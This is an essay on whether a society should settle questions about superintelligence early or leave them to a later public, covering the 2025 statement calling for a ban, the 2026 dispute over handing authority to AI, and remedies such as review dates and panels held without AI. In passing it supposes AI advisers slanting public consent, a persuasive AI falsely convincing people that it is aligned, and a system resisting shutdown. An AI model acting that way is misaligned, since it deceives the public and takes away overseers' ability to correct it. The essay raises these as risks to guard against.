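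## Whether to settle questions about superintelligence early or leave them to a later public

A society that doubts its future judgement could settle some questions about superintelligence now, while people who learned to reason without chatbots still run its institutions. But several of the best-known proposals put off the decision and rely on a later public to make it well.

### Proposals that rely on later judgement

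In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in" (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, described it as a demand for adequate safety measures, which leaves out the requirement for public buy-in.

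The statement does not specify whose support counts, how strong it must be or how to measure it, so the standard is easy to stretch. In a poll that the institute published with the statement, 5% of Americans supported unregulated development, and 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, a figure that seems to include everyone outside the 5%, even people with no opinion. A company in the 2040s could just as easily count people with no opinion as its supporters.

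Requiring two conditions also protects people much better than requiring one only if the two fail independently. Suppose scientists have a one-in-ten chance of wrongly agreeing that a system is safe, and the public has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly supporting it. If these errors are independent, they occur together 1% of the time. If scientists and voters rely on the same AI systems, they could occur together as much as 10% of the time.

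The long reflection is a more ambitious proposal. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophe, then take as long as it needs to work out what future it wants, and only then do things it can't undo. William MacAskill, also a philosopher, described a similar period in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) as an ideal to aim for. The proposal works only if people reason at least as well during the pause as they do today.

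The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* comes closest to planning for a late arrival, recommending that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the online discussion *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the plan's writers adds that by the end of the story "we should mostly be handing off to the AIs", but accepts that it may be very difficult to make AI competent enough at philosophy for that. The people who approved the handoff would have had ten more years of AI advice.

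### The case for waiting and the case for deciding early

The argument for waiting has four premises.

1. People in the 2040s will have evidence that nobody has now, such as tests on much stronger systems and twenty years of records about how AI fails.
2. They will have better tools for weighing that evidence.
3. If development is slow or halted, they can take years over the choice.
4. They can still say yes later, whereas nobody may be able to take superintelligence back once it exists.
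5. Therefore people today should keep the question open and leave the answer to them.

The first premise is the most secure. The third depends on whether a halt would last. If a ban has a 3% chance of collapsing in any given year, it has only about a 54% chance of lasting twenty years. But an early decision against superintelligence would need the same ban to hold, so the risk of collapse is no reason to prefer it to waiting.

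The argument for deciding early starts from what those twenty years could do to the people who would decide.

1. Their capacity to judge may fall, and the decline may reinforce itself.
2. Habits and interests will harden. By 2045 pension funds may own large stakes in AI companies, and ministries may be unable to function without their assistants.
3. A public that takes its advice from AI may simply ratify what its advisers suggest.
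4. Therefore people should settle the main questions while they can still judge them independently.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari holds an extreme version of the first premise. His biggest fear, according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, is that within five, ten or twenty years people will "have no idea what is happening anymore". Yet he also signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which proposes a ban on superintelligence and leaves the decision to lift it to those same people. The two positions are compatible if the ban would prevent the confusion, but it would leave ordinary chatbots, news feeds and assistants in place.

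Whether waiting is better depends on how likely people are to keep reasoning well. To use invented numbers, suppose today's public has a 70% chance of choosing well. A later public, with more evidence, has a 90% chance if it still reasons as well as people do now, but only a 50% chance if it has come to depend on slanted advice. Waiting is then better only if the chance that people's reasoning holds up is more than one half. Existing evidence is not enough to tell whether the real chance is above one half. But a society could begin by waiting, test each year how well people judge claims without AI, and bring the decision forward if their scores kept falling.

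### What can wait and what cannot

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider a different proposal for delay, which is to wait for an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that reliably pursues the goals people intend, and leave hard problems to it. They accept this for problems that will probably arise late, such as governing nanotechnology.

They reject waiting for advanced AI to help with problems that will arise before it exists. A group that used moderately capable AI to seize a country would also control any superintelligence the country later built, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. AI may also disrupt public reasoning before anyone has AI good enough to help manage the disruption.

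Some opportunities also close early. Precedents can last a long time. The last major treaty on outer space, for example, has hardly changed in almost sixty years. New institutions take years to negotiate, and officials take years to learn what they need to know. Rivals also find it easiest to agree to share power while none of them knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Both would then have a reason to sign a sharing agreement in advance, but once one of them has superintelligence, it would no longer have that reason.

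A twenty-year delay gives slow institutions more time to negotiate treaties and train inspectors. But one company or country may pull clearly ahead long before the 2040s, which would end the chance of a sharing agreement well before superintelligence arrived.

People will have to decide without a superintelligence's help whether to build the first one, who should control it and what proof of safety to require. Once built, it could advise on how much authority it should have, but it might have a conflict of interest.

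MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest agreeing early to postpone some decisions. For example, states could agree not to send probes to settle other solar systems for now, which would give people time to deliberate with better help. Decisions about superintelligence could be split in a similar way. People today could set the procedures, and they are well placed to make them fair because they don't yet know who will profit most. Later publics could decide the rest, since they will know more about the systems.

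| Decision | What people could settle early | What a later public would know better |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to build it | Who must agree before a ban ends | How dangerous the latest systems are |
| Who controls it | That no single company or leader may do so alone | Which institution could do the job |
| What proof of safety is enough | That outsiders can inspect the original records | Which tests work |
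| How much authority it has | That its authority lapses unless people renew it | Which tasks it does reliably |

Even procedures bind later people to some extent. MacAskill's 2022 book describes this as the lock-in paradox, in which people may have to lock in some institutions to stop anyone from locking in everything else.

### The dispute of November 2026

AI leaders argued publicly in November 2026 over how much authority superintelligent AI should have. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars and argue that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than any person.

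Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, explains that Amodei opposes letting AI govern but is more open to letting it complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei also accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", because they praise human control without changing their products. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports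 that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei. Amodei, Suleyman and the rivals all had commercial reasons to seem trustworthy, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public the week before.

Observers disagree about Amodei's denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. In a February interview, he had said of life-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, though he has also named many cases where people should stay in charge even if they decide less well. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's writing and the more explicit statements of other Anthropic leaders suggest support for a handover. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public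 record.

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is clear for a car but much less clear for a finance ministry. AI could forecast revenue, draft the budget, check it and answer legislators' questions about it. Each of these is only a task, but together they make up much of the work of governing. A country could hand over control this way without voting on it. The OpenAI executive Dean Ball calls the expectation that AI will end up running society a "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball thinks people in the industry share this expectation because the outcome seems inevitable, even if they don't think it is good.

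Mowshowitz knows of no way to avoid handing authority to AI that isn't at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. If that is right, a later public that voted to lift a ban on building it would also be deciding, perhaps without realising it, to give AI authority.

### Consent that AI has shaped

Most people in this dispute appeal to democracy or human control. But if AI has shaped the public's consent to giving AI authority, that consent cannot by itself show that doing so is wise.

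Suppose 70% of voters in 2045 agree to let a superintelligent system set the national budget. If their AI advisers could have persuaded them to accept an unwise plan just as easily, the vote is not evidence that this plan is wise. Ruling out that possibility would require already knowing whether the advisers were trustworthy, and voters may have no evidence of that except what the advisers tell them.

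Scott Alexander's case for a handover has the same problem. Alexander would let a godlike AI choose its own direction, and humanity's, once people had determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, doubts that anyone could determine this and asks where most of humanity would get to consent. A persuasive AI could also convince people that it was aligned when it was not.

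Other kinds of consent are circular in the same way. Most people who approve of democracy learned about it in a democracy's schools, and patients usually agree to surgery on a surgeon's advice. A patient's consent is still informative because licensing boards, death rates and second opinions provide evidence that the surgeon doesn't control. Consent to AI authority would be more informative if voters had similar evidence, such as accident records kept by people, or AI forecasts from years earlier that anyone could check against what happened. Voters would also need such evidence for a decision to reject AI authority to be informative, because a government could train chatbots to exaggerate the danger.

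A vote can also give a government the right to do something, even if the decision turns out to be unwise. Consent shaped by AI might do the same if voters could inspect the reasons and had heard opposing arguments. But it is hard to see how one year's voters could permanently give away authority on behalf of people who were too young to vote.

### Middle courses

A fixed review date lets people act early while giving a later public a chance to revisit the decision. The Madrid Protocol of 1991, which bans mining in Antarctica, allows its main parties to call for a review from 2048. The ban continues unless the parties agree to change it, so the cautious option stays in place if they deadlock. A ban on superintelligence could work the same way. Authority given to an AI system could instead lapse unless legislators renewed it, just as the British army has long needed parliament to renew its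 consent regularly.

The right to withdraw authority from AI is of little use if nobody can do the work without it. To keep that right usable, a country that let AI run its power grid might have to pay engineers to run the grid themselves for several days a year, even though they would do it less well. A review also can't undo the creation of superintelligence if someone has copied the system or it resists being switched off.

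Fixed dates may come too late if AI advances faster than people expect. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that some agreements take effect only when a defined event occurs. They also propose agreeing in advance on what would mark the start of very rapid AI progress, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. A review could begin at that point, but AI companies would hold most of the evidence about whether they had reached it, and might have reason to deny that they had.

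Requiring a two-thirds majority to build superintelligence would protect a divided public against small shifts in opinion. Covert persuasion that moved 3% of voters could decide an evenly split vote under simple majority rule, but it couldn't raise support from 50% to 67%. The requirement would protect less well against AI advisers that had all leaned the same way for twenty years. It would also let just over a third of voters block a safe system that might cure other people's diseases. A simple majority should probably be enough to withdraw permission, since a two-thirds rule could otherwise keep a bad decision in place.

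Repeated votes would reveal whether enthusiasm fades. Most of the effect of a conversation with AI disappears within ten months, so two votes a year apart would give many people time to reconsider, but they would not reveal a false belief that AI assistants repeated every morning between the votes. The extra year would also delay any benefits, and a rival country might use it to get ahead.

Organisers could test AI's influence more directly by running some panels without it. They could pick a thousand people by lottery and assign them at random to twenty panels of fifty. Half the panels would use AI advisers and mediators, and the other half only documents and human experts. Organisers would need several panels of each type because members influence each other, so any two panels may reach different conclusions by chance. If support for a proposal typically varied by ten percentage points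 between panels of the same type, a gap of less than about nine points between the two types' averages could be due to chance.

A larger difference would show that AI had changed people's conclusions, but not which conclusions were better. The panels without AI might have missed a technical point, so organisers would have to publish both sets of reasons. Even close agreement would be only modestly reassuring, because by 2045 every panellist would have spent years with AI-mediated information, and the human experts would probably have used AI to prepare their evidence. The panels would also be expensive, and organisers would have to stop half the members from consulting AI at home between sessions. Starting them in the late 2020s would provide a baseline and keep at least some people in practice at deliberating without AI.

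Preserving today's reasoning would have much smaller drawbacks than settling the questions now. People could write down what evidence would convince them that superintelligence was safe, before any company has such a system to sell. Scientists similarly register their hypotheses before an experiment because it is tempting to lower the standard after seeing the result. Voters in 2045 could check whether they were accepting weaker evidence than people had demanded in 2026 and, if so, whether there was a good reason for the change.

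Most people would probably ask an assistant what the archive contained instead of reading it, and the assistant might leave out the awkward parts, so some panels could read the original documents. The old standards might also be wrong, because people in 2026 can't foresee every way a much more capable system could fail or be proven safe. Unlike a binding rule, an archive leaves later voters free to ignore such mistakes.

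The US Constitution shows how an early rule can bind people to a serious wrong. Until 1808, it barred Congress from ending the import of enslaved people and barred any amendment of that clause. Congress outlawed the imports from the first day it could, so the fixed date at least limited how long the rule lasted.

Requiring broad agreement does not prevent such mistakes either. In 1927 the US Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold a Virginia law that allowed the state to sterilise people it considered unfit.
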